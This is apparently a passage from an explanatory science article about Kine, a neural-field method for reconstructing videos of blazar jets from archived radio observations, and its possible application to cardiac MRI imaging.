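Kine needs no new telescopes for most other jets. MOJAVE and BEAM-ME have together followed hundreds of blazars, as Live Science notes, and the observations are already in archives. Pablos Rivera considers this Kine's greatest potential. Oliveira reports that the team hopes to fully describe the motion in hundreds of active galaxies. Foschi told Live Science that the method will "drastically change" how astronomers study jets.

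Most of these jets have far fewer observations than 3C 345, typically 5 to 15 epochs. Combining 5 similar epochs would reduce random noise by a factor of only 2.2, and combining 15 would reduce it by a factor of 3.9, compared with about 11 for the video of 3C 345. Fewer epochs also make it harder to distinguish faint parts of the jet from sidelobes.

With fewer observations, the gain in sharpness may hold up better than the gain in dynamic range, since Space Daily reports that much of the gain in sharpness already appeared in single epochs of 3C 345. A jet observed ten times could therefore still get clearly sharper images, even if they don't make a reliable video.

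How closely spaced the observations must be depends on how fast the jet moves across the sky. In the team's simulations of 3C 345, Kine recovered the motion up to about six months from the nearest observation. A knot moving 0.32 milliarcseconds a year covers 0.16 milliarcseconds in that time. If the distance covered is what matters, the limits for other jets would be roughly as follows:

| Motion (milliarcseconds a year) | Furthest from an observation | Longest gap between observations |
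|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 months | 3.2 years |
| 0.32 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 1 | 2 months | 4 months |

By this estimate, ten evenly spaced observations over ten years would be enough for a jet that moves less than about 0.29 milliarcseconds a year. In practice, observations are unevenly spaced, and the simulated jet had many more epochs to support each frame. The estimate also applies only to motion, not to flares.

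A badly calibrated session spoils only one image when each session is imaged separately, but in a joint fit it can also affect the frames around it, especially if few other observations constrain them. The team would have to repeat its simulations with each jet's observing dates and noise before relying on the video.

BL Lacertae, the most frequently observed galaxy in MOJAVE's collection up to 2016, would be an obvious early choice. Kine could also be applied to BEAM-ME's observations of 3C 345 itself, which were about five weeks apart on average from 2015 to 2023. The work on 3C 279 has already shown that Kine can use data from this programme.

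A larger sample would also help test the shock-wave model. One jet in which knots and plasma move at similar speeds may be unusual, but finding the same in dozens of jets, including some seen from larger angles, would strengthen the evidence against the model. If the knots moved faster than the plasma in many of them, that would show that Kine and optical flow can detect such a difference.

### From radio telescopes to MRI

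Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) might seem to have little in common with radio astronomy, but the central equation is the same. An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make the magnetization of hydrogen nuclei in the body rotate. It then makes the field slightly stronger on one side for a moment. Nuclei on that side rotate faster and get ahead, so the direction of the magnetization varies across the body in a pattern of stripes. The receiver picks up the sum of all their signals,

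s(kₓ, k_y) = ∫∫ ρ(x, y) e^(−2πi(kₓx + k_yy)) dx dy,

where ρ is the strength of the signal from each place. The numbers kₓ and k_y describe the spacing and tilt of the stripes, just as u and v do for a pair of antennas. Each measurement is one Fourier component of the image.

An MRI operator can choose which components to measure, but the scanner can't measure them all at once. Suppose an image needs 128 lines of measurements and each line takes 3 milliseconds. The whole image takes 384 milliseconds, more than a third of a heartbeat at 60 beats a minute. To show the heart in frames of 48 milliseconds, the scanner could measure only 16 lines per frame, an eighth of what a full image needs.

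Hospitals commonly get around this by collecting the lines over several heartbeats and sorting them by the stage of the beat. In this example, eight beats would supply all 128 lines for every frame. The patient usually has to hold their breath, and the images are worse if the heart beats irregularly, because lines from different beats no longer match.

A neural field is another solution, because the forward model can predict each line for the moment when the scanner measured it. The fit then works much as it does in Kine, except that the forward model must multiply the image by the sensitivity of each receiver coil before computing its Fourier components. A scanner has several of these coils, and each is more sensitive to the tissue near it.

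Kine's reported uses so far are all in astronomy, but the University of Toronto describes its possible uses as reaching "well beyond astronomy", and Oliveira mentions MRI as a prospect. For MRI, its code would need a new forward model and settings suited to the body. For instance, a network that receives only the time has no built-in link between one heartbeat and the next, so adding the stage of the beat as an input might help.

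Unlike astronomers, medical researchers can often check whether their images are correct. They can scan a moving artificial heart whose motion they know, or take a complete set of measurements, hide most of them from the network and compare its images with those from the full set. They can also make stronger assumptions about motion. Heart muscle usually changes little in brightness as it moves, so a penalty based on the optical flow equation would suit the heart better than a jet.

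Such checks would be essential, because a network biased towards gradual change might smooth over a symptom a doctor was looking for, such as part of the heart wall briefly failing to move with the rest.
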